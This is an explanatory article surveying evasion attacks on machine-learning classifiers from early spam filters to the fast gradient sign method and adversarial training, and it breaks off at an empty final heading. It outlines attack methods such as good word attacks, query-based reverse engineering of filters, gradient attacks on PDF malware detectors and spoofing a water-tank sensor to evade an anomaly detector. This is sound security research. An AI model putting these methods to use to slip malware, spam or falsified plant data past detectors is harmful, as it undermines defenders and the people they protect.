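# Evasion attacks on machine-learning classifiers since 2014

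## What an evasion attack is

An evasion attack is a change to an input that makes a trained machine-learning classifier give the wrong output. For example, a spammer might pad an advertisement with harmless words until the filter lets it through, or a researcher might alter the pixels of a photograph too slightly for people to notice but enough to make an image-recognition program name the wrong object. Security researchers have studied evasion attacks since 2004, at first mostly on spam filters. The attacks became a central concern of machine-learning security after 2014, when image classifiers built on deep neural networks proved just as easy to fool.

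A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as spam and legitimate mail. Its developers collect examples with known labels, and a training algorithm adjusts the program's numerical parameters until its outputs mostly agree with those labels. Other software first turns each email or photograph into a list of numbers called features, such as how often each word occurs or how bright each pixel is. A classifier with two categories typically computes a single score from the features and compares it with a threshold. The inputs whose score is exactly at the threshold form the decision boundary, which separates the inputs that receive one label from those that receive the other.

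An evasion attack alters an input so that it crosses the classifier's decision boundary but keeps the properties that matter to the attacker. Deep-learning papers usually call the altered input an adversarial example.

An evasion attack is easiest to follow on a linear spam filter, which gives every word a fixed weight and adds up the weights of the words in a message. Suppose the filter flags any message that scores above 1, and an advertisement scores 3.5. Some words occur mainly in legitimate mail, so training has given them negative weights. The spammer adds three of these words, each with a weight of −0.9. This lowers the score by 2.7 to 0.8, and the message passes. The message still advertises the same thing, and the filter is unchanged. *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, by Lowd and Meek, gave this method its current name, the good word attack.

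In a poisoning attack, the spammer might instead get doctored messages into the filter's training data, so that the trained filter gives the spammer's favourite words the wrong weights. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes poisoning, which happens during training, from evasion, which happens after deployment. A backdoor attack spans both stages. The attacker corrupts the training data so that the model reacts to a chosen pattern, and later adds that pattern to the inputs they want to get past the model.

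### The attack as an optimisation

The spammer in the example had a choice of words and a limit on how many they could add before the message became unreadable. Most research on evasion puts the attacker's problem in that form. Write x for the original input, y for its correct label and f for the classifier. A loss function L measures how wrong an output is, and a distance D measures how far the changed input x′ lies from x. The attacker then solves:

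maximise L(f(x′), y) over all x′ such that D(x, x′) ≤ ε

The attacker looks for the input within distance ε of the original on which the classifier errs most. The limit ε is the perturbation budget. For the spam filter, D counts added words, and the score can stand in for the loss because the lower a spam message scores, the worse the filter's mistake. If no word in the vocabulary weighs less than −0.9, a budget of two words lets the spammer lower the score only to 1.7, which the filter still flags. A budget of three lets the spammer lower it to 0.8, and the message gets through. A claim about whether the filter will catch a message under attack therefore means very little unless it states the budget.

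An attacker can find the exact optimum against a linear filter by sorting the vocabulary by weight. This does not work for a neural network, because the effect of changing one feature depends on the values of all the others. Attackers usually use the gradient instead, which lists how fast the score or loss changes as each feature changes. For a linear classifier, the gradient of the score is the list of weights, which is the same for every input. For a network, the attacker computes the gradient at the current input, takes a small step in the most damaging direction, and repeats, moving the input back within the budget whenever a step exceeds it. This search can stall at a point that is better than its neighbours but not the best within the budget.

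Robustness is usually measured by robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues note in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that the true worst case is usually intractable to compute, so researchers have to approximate it. A successful attack proves that a damaging input exists, but a poor search can miss one, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value.

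A second way to set the problem is to look for the smallest change that produces an error and report its size. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) point out that an input that barely crosses the boundary is easy to stop, because a slight shift of the threshold catches it. Lowering the threshold to 0.5, for example, would catch the spam message at 0.8, but if the spammer had added five words, the message would have scored −1.0 and still got through. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) call it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimal. They say the smallest change is a good measure of a model's sensitivity, but an attacker who can make a larger change will do so. They recommend that evaluators plot accuracy against the size of the change allowed.

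### Measuring the size of a change

For images, the distance D is nearly always one of three norms. A norm boils a whole list of changes down to one number, and the three do so differently:

- ℓ0 counts how many features changed, however much each of them changed.
- ℓ2 is ordinary straight-line distance: square every change, add the squares and take the square root.
- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single feature, however many others changed too.

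We can compare two ways of altering a greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels, with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

| Change | ℓ0 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One black pixel turned white | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All 10,000 pixels made brighter by 0.01 | 10,000 | 1 | 0.01 |

The two changes are equally large under ℓ2. An ℓ0 budget of a few pixels would allow only the first change, and a tight ℓ∞ budget would allow only the second. Image files commonly store brightness in whole steps from 0 to 255, so papers often write an ℓ∞ budget as a fraction. A budget of 8/255 means that no pixel may change by more than eight steps, about 3% of the range. The spammer's word limit is closest to an ℓ0 budget.

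These norms only roughly approximate what a person would notice. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, use all three and say that none is a perfect measure of perceptual similarity. Shifting a photograph a few pixels sideways can register as a large change under every one of them, though nobody would mistake the result for a different object. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm-bounded attackers are a poor match for real threats. They argue that such attackers are still worth studying because the problem is well defined, and because a model that fails against such a restricted attacker will almost certainly fail against a more realistic one. Resisting the restricted attacker does not show that a model would resist a realistic one. In malware detection, they add, the size of the change may not matter at all, because the program only has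 to remain harmful and nobody checks whether it resembles its earlier version.

### The threat model: goal, knowledge, capability

A claim that an attack works, or that a model withstands it, depends on assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Researchers state these assumptions in a threat model.

Attackers' goals differ mainly in how specific the error must be. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier assigns any wrong label, while a targeted attack needs one chosen wrong label, such as "speed-limit sign" for a stop sign. Targeted attacks are harder, and Carlini and Wagner treat untargeted attacks as strictly weaker. With only two categories the distinction disappears, but the direction of the error still matters. A malware author wants a malicious file to be classified as harmless and has little use for the opposite mistake.

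An attacker's method depends most on what they know about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters, and can compute gradients directly. Few outsiders have this access, but evaluators assume it because it gives the worst case and because security engineers have long held that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret.

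An attacker without access to the target model's internals can build a surrogate that imitates it. They gather data of the kind the target classifies, label it with the target's own outputs where they can get them, and train the surrogate on it. They then run a white-box attack on the surrogate. Inputs that fool the surrogate often fool the target too, a tendency researchers call transferability.

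Other attackers use no surrogate and rely on queries alone, so how much they learn depends on what the classifier returns. If the spam filter reports its scores, the spammer can add one word, see the score fall from 3.5 to 2.6, and work out that word's weight from the difference. If it reports only "spam" or "not spam", the spammer may add two words with no visible effect before a third changes the label. Attacks that rely on labels alone therefore tend to work close to the decision boundary, where a small change is enough to alter the label. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent query attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, which is few for a researcher but possibly a lot for someone whose account a provider may block.

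Surrogate and query-only attacks are both commonly called black-box, although Biggio and Roli classify the surrogate case as grey-box when the attacker knows which features the model uses. They also doubt that any attacker starts with no knowledge. Someone attacking a malware detector, for example, knows that it detects malware and has to find out roughly which features it uses. If the detector analyzes how programs behave while they run, inserting code that never runs will not change its output.

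Capability covers what the attacker can alter and by how much. In an evasion attack, the attacker can alter inputs but not training data. The budget limits the size of the change, and the application adds other limits. Pixel values, for example, must stay within their range. In a malicious PDF, as Biggio and colleagues observe, the attacker can add content but cannot feasibly remove it, and one addition may change several features at once. Researchers often also assume, without saying so, that the attacker can write directly into the list of numbers the model receives.

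### Feature space and problem space

The assumption that an attacker can set each feature independently is nearly true for an uploaded image file, where the features are the pixels. It fails for other inputs, so researchers distinguish the feature space (the numbers a classifier receives) from the problem space (the real objects from which software computes those numbers).

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) targets DREBIN, a widely studied detector of Android malware. DREBIN represents an app as a long list of ones and zeros, each recording whether the app contains some component, such as a permission, a web address or a piece of the interface. For a malicious app that sends text messages to expensive numbers, an attacker working in feature space might find that the app would pass if the entry for "may send text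 messages" changed from one to zero and an entry typical of harmless apps changed from zero to one. But deleting the permission from the app's file disables the malware. Adding the harmless component means adding working code, with its parameters and any other code it calls, which can switch on further entries that the attacker didn't choose and that may push the score in either direction.

The underlying difficulty is that no general procedure turns an altered feature vector back into a working program, and some vectors correspond to no working program. The mapping from file to feature vector also has no gradient, since a file cannot contain 1% of a permission. *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (2021), a survey, describes the same obstacle for Windows programs. Pierazzi and colleagues formalise the constraints that a realistic change has to meet and prove that a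 problem-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists under the corresponding limits, though the converse does not hold. A successful attack on feature vectors alone therefore meets a necessary condition for a problem-space attack but does not produce malware that evades a classifier.

An attacker who targets a road sign cannot set the pixels that a car's classifier receives, but can put stickers on the sign. The image also depends on the car's distance and angle, the light and the camera, and the attacker cannot change the background. The attacker therefore looks for a pattern of stickers that works across many views, rather than one exact set of pixel values. The stickers are usually visible, but they have to look innocent to a passer-by, as graffiti might. This requirement is looser than invisibility, and no norm captures it.

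The car is a cyber-physical system, one in which computers sense and control physical equipment, as are power grids and water plants. Operators of industrial plants often have few recorded attacks from which to train a two-category classifier, so they may instead use an anomaly detector, a model that learns normal behaviour and raises an alarm when the data depart from it. An attacker can evade this detector too by altering its input. Suppose a model of a water tank predicts a level of 2.0 metres and raises an alarm when the reading differs by more than 0.5 metres. A true reading of 2.6 would trigger the alarm, but an attacker who controls the sensor's signal can report 2.4 and prevent it while the tank keeps filling. The false reading also has to fit the rest of the plant's data. If a pump has been running for an hour and the reported level has hardly risen, a detector that compares the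 two can still raise the alarm, so the attacker has to falsify the pump's signal as well.

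## 2004 to 2013: spam filters, malicious PDFs and the first gradient attacks

### A spam filter trained to beat another

Bayesian spam filters had become common by 2003. A Bayesian filter counts how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, and divides the spam frequency by the legitimate one. Multiplying these ratios for all the words in a message gives an estimate of the odds that the message is spam. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the filter is linear, and each word's weight is the logarithm of its ratio. A word that occurs 20 times as often in legitimate mail as in spam has a weight of about −3. Researchers call the standard version naive Bayes because it treats every word as independent of the others.

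Paul Graham, a programmer who helped make these filters popular, reported in *So Far, So Good* (2003) that his own filter still caught more than 99.7% of spam. He wrote that spammers could get past a Bayesian filter only by adding more good words or using fewer bad ones. In December 2002 he had argued that adding good words was a poor option, because the most innocent words, such as the names of a recipient's friends, differ from person to person, and he thought spammers could not find them out.

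At a 2004 conference at MIT, John Graham-Cumming presented two attacks on POPFile, a Bayesian spam filter he had written. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) describes both. The first added random words to a short spam message, and only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. The second also put a web bug in each message, an image that the recipient's mail program fetches from the sender's server, so the simulated spammer could tell which messages had arrived. Whenever one arrived, Graham-Cumming trained a second Bayesian filter on the random words in it. After 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that could get a spam message past the first filter.

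Graham-Cumming called this attack impractical, and a mail program that refuses to load remote images defeats it. Microsoft turned off HTML rendering in Outlook Express by default with Windows XP Service Pack 2, a change that Coding Horror's *POPFile vs. POPFile* welcomed for this reason. But a spammer could also find good words without any feedback. In *spam classification breaker*, a post to a Python mailing list, Graham-Cumming (2004) describes collecting uncommon words that appeared near his email address on the web. About 40% of them were "pure ham" (ham is the usual slang for legitimate mail). The method worked less well than the web bug, but it was practical, and it weakened Graham's argument that spammers could not discover a recipient's personal vocabulary. The test covered only one person, though, and he had a large public archive of posts.

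### Classification as a game

Graham-Cumming's simulated spammer adapted to a filter that did not adapt in return. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) worked out how a filter should adapt by treating spam filtering as a game between two players, Classifier and Adversary. Classifier gains from correct labels and loses from wrong ones, and it loses more for blocking legitimate mail. Adversary gains a fixed amount for every spam that gets through and loses some of that gain with every change to a message, so it alters a message only if it can get past the filter and still come out ahead.

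Game theorists would normally look for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Dalvi and colleagues judged finding one intractable in general, because the number of possible strategies grows doubly exponentially with the number of features. They instead computed one move for each player.

Adversary moves first, against an ordinary naive Bayes filter, and looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that brings the message's score below the threshold. If every added word costs the same, it starts with the words that lower the score most. If costs differ, for example because longer words cost more, the choice is a version of the knapsack problem, which has no known fast exact method. Dalvi and colleagues solved it approximately by rounding the scores to multiples of a fixed step.

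Classifier then replies. When a message x′ arrives, the improved filter has to allow for every original spam x that Adversary would have turned into x′. If A(x) stands for Adversary's altered version of x, the probability of seeing x′ as spam becomes:

P_A(x′ | spam) = sum of P(x | spam) over all x such that A(x) = x′

The formula therefore treats a message as suspicious if it would look like spam without a few very innocent words. It also helps some legitimate mail. An adversary who could easily disguise an obvious spam would not send it unaltered, so a message that looks like undisguised spam is more likely to be genuine.

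Dalvi and colleagues tested the two moves on Ling-Spam, which contains 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. The table gives the number of spam messages that each filter missed when blocking a legitimate message counted as ten times as bad as missing a spam message.

| What the spammer may do | Standard filter | Adversary-aware filter |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | not reported |
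| Add up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Add up to 200 characters | 477 | 94 |
| Replace up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The standard filter missed every spam message once the spammer could add 20 words. The adversary-aware filter recovered almost all of the loss because it was designed with exact knowledge of the attack. The model assumes that each player knows the other's costs and gains. Dalvi and colleagues concede that this is unlikely in practice, but they think rough guesses are plausible.

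They also ran the game for more rounds, with Adversary learning a new model of the filter each time. When Adversary could only add words, neither player settled on a fixed strategy. The innocent words Adversary added most often soon appeared in so much spam that the filter began to treat them as suspicious. Adversary then stopped using them, they became innocent again, and the cycle restarted.

### Reverse-engineering a linear filter

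A real spammer cannot read the filter's weights. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) dropped the assumption that the attacker has perfect knowledge of the classifier and let the attacker query it instead. The attacker starts with one example of each label and can submit any input to see whether the classifier labels it malicious. The attacker also has an ideal message, the one with the best sales pitch, and a penalty for each departure from it. The goal is to find a message that passes the filter with close to the lowest possible penalty. The attacker needs to learn only enough about the decision boundary to find such a message.

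Lowd and Meek call a type of classifier learnable in this sense if the number of queries grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of features and the length of the numbers involved. For a linear classifier with continuous features, their method works as follows:

1. Start from the malicious example and change one feature at a time to match the harmless one. At some point the label flips, so the last feature changed must carry weight.
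2. Adjust that feature by repeated halving until the input is almost exactly on the decision boundary, then move it one unit further into harmless territory.
3. Change each of the other features on its own until the label flips back. A feature that has to move by 2 units to do this has half the weight of the reference feature.
4. Return to the ideal message and change only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost, until the message passes.

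Changing a single feature is enough because both the score and the cost are linear, so any other feature would achieve the same reduction at a higher cost. The method guarantees a cost within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum. The attacker chooses the margin of error ε, and a smaller margin takes more queries.

Spam filters usually record only whether a word is present, which makes the problem harder. Lowd and Meek prove that even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the label is NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient general method. The attacker can still do well without knowing which words affect the label if every word changed counts equally. They start from the legitimate message and list all its differences from the ideal spam. They undo any difference that the message doesn't need to pass the filter, and replace any two differences with a single new one if the result still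 passes. They stop when neither step works.

The attacker never ends up with more than twice the minimum number of changes. Suppose the attacker stops at 21 changes although 10 would have been enough. The best of those 10 must do more than the two weakest of the 21 combined, so the attacker could have replaced those two with it and would not have stopped. The full proof also handles changes that the two solutions share.

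Lowd and Meek tested this method on two linear filters that set their weights differently, naive Bayes and maximum entropy. They trained both on 500,000 Hotmail messages labelled by their recipients. The attacker could choose from 23,000 dictionary words or the 1,000 most common words in the training mail.

| Filter | Words available | Median words changed | Median queries | Most queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
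| Naive Bayes | 23,000 | 23 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 | 34 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 23,000 | 10 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 | 12 | 10,000 | 95,000 |

The median result was within 17% of the minimum cost for every combination, and the worst was 50% above the minimum, well within the guarantee. These figures exclude runs in which the attacker never found a word that changed the label, which made up 16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% of runs against maximum entropy.

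A polynomial number of queries can still be very large. Each query in this experiment stands for an email to a test account, and few spammers would send 261,000 emails to disguise one message. Lowd and Meek point out that they designed the method to be easy to analyse and that using knowledge of email would cut the number considerably. The guarantee also assumes that the filter does not change during the attack. They left open whether the attack would work on a filter that is retrained often. According to Graham-Cumming, they found in their companion paper on good word attacks that retraining was effective against all the attacks they tried.

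### Causative and exploratory attacks

By the middle of the decade, researchers were using the same words for different attacks. Graham-Cumming's 2006 article, for example, uses "poisoning" both for adding words to a message to get it past a trained filter and for corrupting the mail from which a filter learns. The same year, Barreno and colleagues proposed a taxonomy that separates the two. As Biggio and Roli describe it, an attack is causative if the attacker can alter the training data and exploratory if they can alter only the inputs to a trained model. An attack violates integrity if malicious inputs get through while the system otherwise works normally, and availability if it disrupts the system for legitimate users.

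Evasion attacks are exploratory attacks on integrity. Spam research had already produced examples of causative attacks on integrity and availability, which Graham-Cumming's article covers.

In 2004, Stern, Mason and Shepherd attacked the availability of a spam filter by adding common English words to the spam used for training and testing. The filter came to associate these words with spam and blocked more legitimate mail. The share of flagged messages that were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

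Graham-Cumming's own causative attack targeted integrity. He set up a filter that retrained itself on every message, using its own classification as the label, and sent it spam messages that each contained one invented eight-letter word. These unique words lowered the calculated spam probability of every real spam word. He needed 341,700 of these messages to reduce the detection rate from 99.80% to just under 97%, which let 101 of 3,417 real spam messages through.

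An exploratory attack on availability disrupts a trained system through its inputs alone. In a conference talk also titled *Wild Patterns*, Biggio (2025) gives sponge attacks as a later example. These attacks use inputs designed to consume as much computation as possible.

### The hope that nonlinear classifiers would resist

The attacks on spam filters all relied on the filters being linear. If each word has a fixed weight, an attacker who finds a word that lowers the spam score can use it in any message. In a nonlinear classifier, the same change may help in one file and do nothing in another. As late as 2013, some researchers thought this made nonlinear classifiers hard to evade.

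Šrndić and Laskov published evidence for this view that year. Their detector recognised malicious PDF files from the way the objects inside a file are nested. It used a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that scores an input by comparing it with stored training examples. They tried a linear version and a nonlinear one with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, a measure of similarity that falls off quickly with distance. The same attack succeeded against the linear version half the time, but against the RBF version for only 0.025% of malicious files.

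In the passage that Biggio quotes, Šrndić and Laskov say they have no rigorous explanation for this robustness. They suspected that the kernel hid the true features behind a transformation "mathematically hard to invert". The experiment showed only that the most aggressive strategy its designers could think of had failed. An attacker does not need to invert the transformation if they can find out which small change lowers the score.

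### Gradient descent on the classifier's score

Biggio and colleagues built their 2013 attack on this idea. Let g(x) be the classifier's score, positive for malicious files and negative for legitimate ones, and let x⁰ be the attacker's original file. The attacker solves:

minimise g(x) over all x such that d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

Here d measures the size of the change and d_max is the perturbation budget. The attacker aims for the lowest score within the budget and does not stop at the decision boundary.

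The attack takes fixed-length steps down the gradient, staying within the budget, and stops when a step barely improves the result. Keyword counts cannot change by fractions, so for such features the attack picks the permitted change that best matches the gradient.

This procedure also works on an SVM with an RBF kernel, because the SVM's score has a simple derivative. The score is a weighted sum of the sample x's similarities to stored examples xᵢ, each of the form exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²), where γ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. Lowering the score by gradient descent pushes the sample away from the stored malicious examples and towards the stored legitimate ones. Examples that are very far away have almost no effect.

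That last property can cause the attack to stall. Suppose a classifier accepts files in one small region as legitimate and labels everything else malicious. Far from that region, the score barely changes, so the gradient gives little indication of how to modify a malicious file. The score is also unreliable in regions without training data, because training did not constrain it there. An attacker using a surrogate may reach a region where the surrogate's score is low but the target's is not.

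Biggio and colleagues therefore added a term that draws the sample towards known legitimate files:

F(x) = g(x) − (λ/n) · sum of k((x − xᵢ)/h) over n known legitimate files xᵢ

The function k is close to 1 when x is near the legitimate file xᵢ and close to 0 when it is far away, and h sets how far its influence reaches. The attack now minimises F, which falls when the score falls or when x becomes more like legitimate files. The weight λ sets the balance between the two, and λ = 0 removes the extra term. They call this term the mimicry term, after earlier attacks that disguised malicious network traffic as normal traffic. It makes the route less direct, so the attacker may need more changes to reach the same score.

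### Results on digits and PDF files

Biggio and colleagues demonstrated the effect of the mimicry term on handwritten digits. They trained a linear SVM on 100 images to tell 3s from 7s, then attacked an image of a 3 with full knowledge of the classifier. The budget allowed a total change of 5,000 grey levels, roughly enough to turn 20 black pixels white. Without the mimicry term, the score fell quickly and the classifier reported a 7, although the image only weakly resembled one. Adding the term made the score fall more slowly, and the final image looked like a blend of a 3 and a 7.

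The main experiment used 500 malicious PDF files from a public collection and 500 harmless ones from the web. Each random split used half the files for training and half for testing. The features were counts of about 100 keywords that name the kinds of object in a file. The attack could only raise these counts, by appending a new version of the file with more objects. The limit on added keywords ranged up to 50. Biggio and colleagues set each detector to wrongly flag 0.5% of harmless files and measured how many malicious files it missed.

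With full knowledge and no mimicry term, the attack almost always evaded the linear SVM after adding 5 to 10 keywords. Because a linear classifier's gradient is constant, the attack kept adding the same keyword, usually /Linearized, until it reached the experiment's limit of 100 per feature. The RBF SVM took more added keywords to evade, and neural networks with a single hidden layer seemed much more robust than either SVM.

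Much of the networks' apparent robustness came from the attack getting stuck. The output of these networks passes through a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the function is almost flat near both ends. An input of 10, for example, gives an output of 0.99995 and a slope of about 0.00005. So for many malicious files, the attack had almost no gradient to follow and barely moved. The mimicry term gave the attack a direction, and it evaded the networks far more often. The term also raised the success rate against the RBF SVM, but it made attacks on the linear SVM less efficient because they no longer took the shortest route.

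Biggio and colleagues then tested an attacker without access to the trained model. This attacker knew the features and the type of classifier, but had to train a surrogate classifier on 100 files labelled by the target, a fifth of the number used to train the target. Without the mimicry term, the attacks succeeded only slightly less often than with full knowledge. Keeping the trained model secret therefore offered little protection in this setting, although the attack would have been harder if the attacker had also had to guess the features.

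The experiment was small, and its detectors used different features from Šrndić and Laskov's, so it did not directly test their RBF detector. In 2014, Šrndić and Laskov used the gradient attack themselves and showed that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable to it, as Biggio notes.

Biggio and colleagues suggested that developers could train classifiers to draw a tighter boundary around legitimate files, which would force attackers to imitate those files more closely. A malicious PDF can do this only to a limited extent, because it must still contain a working exploit. They also suggested adding attack samples to the training data, the idea behind adversarial training. They expected that any such gain in security would probably bring more false alarms.

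## 2014 and 2015: deep image classifiers are fooled by tiny changes

The neural networks that Biggio and colleagues attacked in 2013 had only one hidden layer, but image recognition was already moving to much larger networks. A deep network passes an image through many layers. Each layer computes new features from the previous layer's output, so developers do not have to choose the features themselves. In 2012, a deep network called AlexNet won the yearly contest on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by a wide margin.

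Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that deep networks can mislabel an image after a change too small to see. The networks did well on photographs they had not seen in training, so it had seemed safe to assume that they would give the correct label to everything in a small neighbourhood around an image. The paper calls this a smoothness assumption, based on the fact that tiny changes to an image do not normally change what it shows. The paper appeared online in December 2013 and at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2014.

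### The smallest change that produces a chosen label

Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change r that makes a network f give an image x a chosen wrong label t. This is hard to solve exactly for a deep network, so they minimised a weighted sum instead:

minimise c·‖r‖ + L(f(x + r), t), with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1

The first term keeps the change small, and the second pushes the output towards the label t. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. They solved the problem for different values of c to find the smallest change that still produced the wrong label. Their solver, L-BFGS, follows the gradient, as the 2013 attack on PDF detectors did, but it also estimates how the gradient changes, which lets it take better steps.

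They attacked several small classifiers trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, as well as AlexNet and a network with about a billion parameters that had learned its features from YouTube images. On every network, the attack found an adversarial example close to the original for every image they tried. In one demonstration, AlexNet labelled altered photographs of different objects as ostriches.

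Szegedy and colleagues measured the size of each change as the square root of the average squared change per pixel. The average size for AlexNet was 0.0065, or less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Fooling the MNIST classifiers typically took about 0.06, or 15 steps. Random noise was far less damaging. When the researchers added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the digits, people could hardly read them, but a network still classified about half of them correctly.

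### The same images fool other networks

The altered images also fooled networks the attack had never used, which was the more important finding for security. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves, trained networks on each half, and tested every network on images altered to fool one of the others. The table shows the error rates for images altered to fool one network from the first half.

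| Network classifying the images | Change of about 0.06 | Same change enlarged to 0.1 | Random noise of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network under attack | 100% | 100% | 2.6% |
| Different architecture, same half | 26.2% | 98% | 2.8% |
| Same architecture, other half | 5.9% | 43% | 2.7% |

At their original size, the changes rarely fooled a network trained on different images. The attack had stopped just past the first network's decision boundary, and another network's boundary lies in a slightly different place. Enlarging the same changes raised the second network's error rate to 43%. An attacker could therefore train a surrogate on their own data and expect to fool the target fairly often by making the changes larger than the minimum needed to fool the surrogate.

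Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples occupy "pockets" of input space. The pockets are so improbable that test images and random noise would rarely land in one, but there are so many that almost every image is close to one. This explains why random noise is harmless, but not why separately trained networks would have their pockets in the same places.

### Many small changes add up

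A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) posted a simpler explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear classifiers, and that a linear classifier with enough inputs will always be easy to fool.

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, three colour values for each pixel. Suppose a linear classifier gives each input a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and an attacker may change each input by up to ε = 8/255, about 0.031. The attacker raises every input with a positive weight and lowers every input with a negative one. Each change adds only 0.01 × 0.031, or about 0.0003, to the score, but all 3,072 changes together raise it by about 0.96.

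If the attacker chose the direction of each change at random instead, most of the changes would cancel out. The typical total of n random steps grows with the square root of n, so the score would shift by only about 0.017. The deliberate shift is larger by a factor of the square root of 3,072, or about 55. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the size many ImageNet networks accept, the factor is 388.

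In general, if each of n inputs can change by at most ε and the weights have an average size of m, the worst-case change shifts the score by ε·m·n. The shift therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though the limit on each input stays the same. A shift of 0.96 toward the threshold would change the label of an image that clears it by 0.5, but not of one that clears it by 3. Random noise of the same size would almost never change either label.

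Designers build deep networks from nearly linear parts because such networks are easier to train, although the networks are not linear overall. One common part, the rectified linear unit, passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that a change designed to fool a linear classifier should therefore fool deep networks too.

### The fast gradient sign method

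This idea led to an attack that takes a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

The attacker computes the gradient of the loss L with respect to each input value, keeps only its sign, and moves the value by ε in that direction. This is the strongest possible attack on a linear classifier with two labels under an ℓ∞ budget. On a deep network it is an approximation, but it needs only one gradient computation, while L-BFGS needs many.

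In the paper's best-known example, the network GoogLeNet labels a photograph of a panda "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After a change of about one brightness step per pixel, it labels the photograph "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues also measured error rates on whole test sets. CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and maxout is a type of deep network.

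| Classifier and data | ε | Error before attack | Error under attack | Average confidence in wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST 3s and 7s | 0.25 | 1.6% | 99% | not reported |
| Softmax regression, MNIST | 0.25 | not reported | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network, MNIST | 0.25 | about 1% | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | not reported | 87.15% | 96.6% |

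The first two classifiers are linear and did at least as badly as the deep ones, which is evidence against the idea that depth or extreme nonlinearity causes the problem. The MNIST budget of 0.25 is a quarter of the whole brightness range, and the changes are easy to see. People can still read the digits because almost all the pixels in the original images are black or white.

Goodfellow and colleagues also used the linear view to explain why adversarial examples transfer between models. If the direction of a change matters more than the exact point it reaches, adversarial examples fill broad regions instead of small pockets. Networks trained on the same task learn similar weights, so a direction that harms one probably harms another. They tested this by giving images that fooled a maxout network to a softmax classifier and an RBF network, which responds only to inputs close to stored points.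 When the softmax classifier and the maxout network were both wrong, they gave the same label 84.6% of the time. For the RBF network and the maxout network, the figure was 54.3%.

The RBF network resembles the nonlinear classifiers that had seemed hard to evade in 2013. It misclassified 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered digits. A user could have rejected most of these errors by ignoring low-confidence answers. Goodfellow and colleagues tried to build deep networks with the same property, but every version nonlinear enough to resist the attack had a high error rate on its training data.

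### The first practical adversarial training

Szegedy and colleagues had already tried mixing adversarial examples into the training data of a small network, and its test error fell below 1.2%. But L-BFGS was too slow for them to do this on a large scale. The fast gradient sign method made new examples cheap enough to generate throughout training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained their network on the average of two losses:

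½·L(f(x), y) + ½·L(f(x′), y)

Here x′ is the altered image that the attack produces from x against the current network, so the altered images change as the network learns. This training lowered a maxout network's error on ordinary MNIST digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. With a larger network and a different rule for when to stop, the average error over five runs fell to 0.782%. The best comparable result was 0.79%, which is too close for the difference to mean much.

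The error rate on digits altered by the fast gradient sign method fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. The network's average confidence in its remaining wrong answers was still 81.4%. Adversarial examples made for the original network fooled the new one 19.6% of the time, so an attacker using the old network as a surrogate did about as well as one with full access to the new network.

In two control experiments, Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether training with random changes would work as well. They trained one network on digits with ε randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel, and another on digits with each pixel randomly changed by up to ε. The networks' error rates under attack were 86.2% and 90.4%, close to that of the network trained on unaltered digits. The linearity calculation predicts this result, because random changes rarely produce a difficult image.

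They also ruled out two other remedies. An ensemble of twelve networks misclassified 91.1% of digits altered to fool the ensemble as a whole. A network trained both to classify digits and to model what they look like misclassified 97.5% of altered digits.

The 17.9% figure measures resistance to one single-step attack. Researchers later found that attacks with many small steps, like those Biggio and colleagues used in 2013, could defeat networks trained this way.

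### Testing the linear explanation

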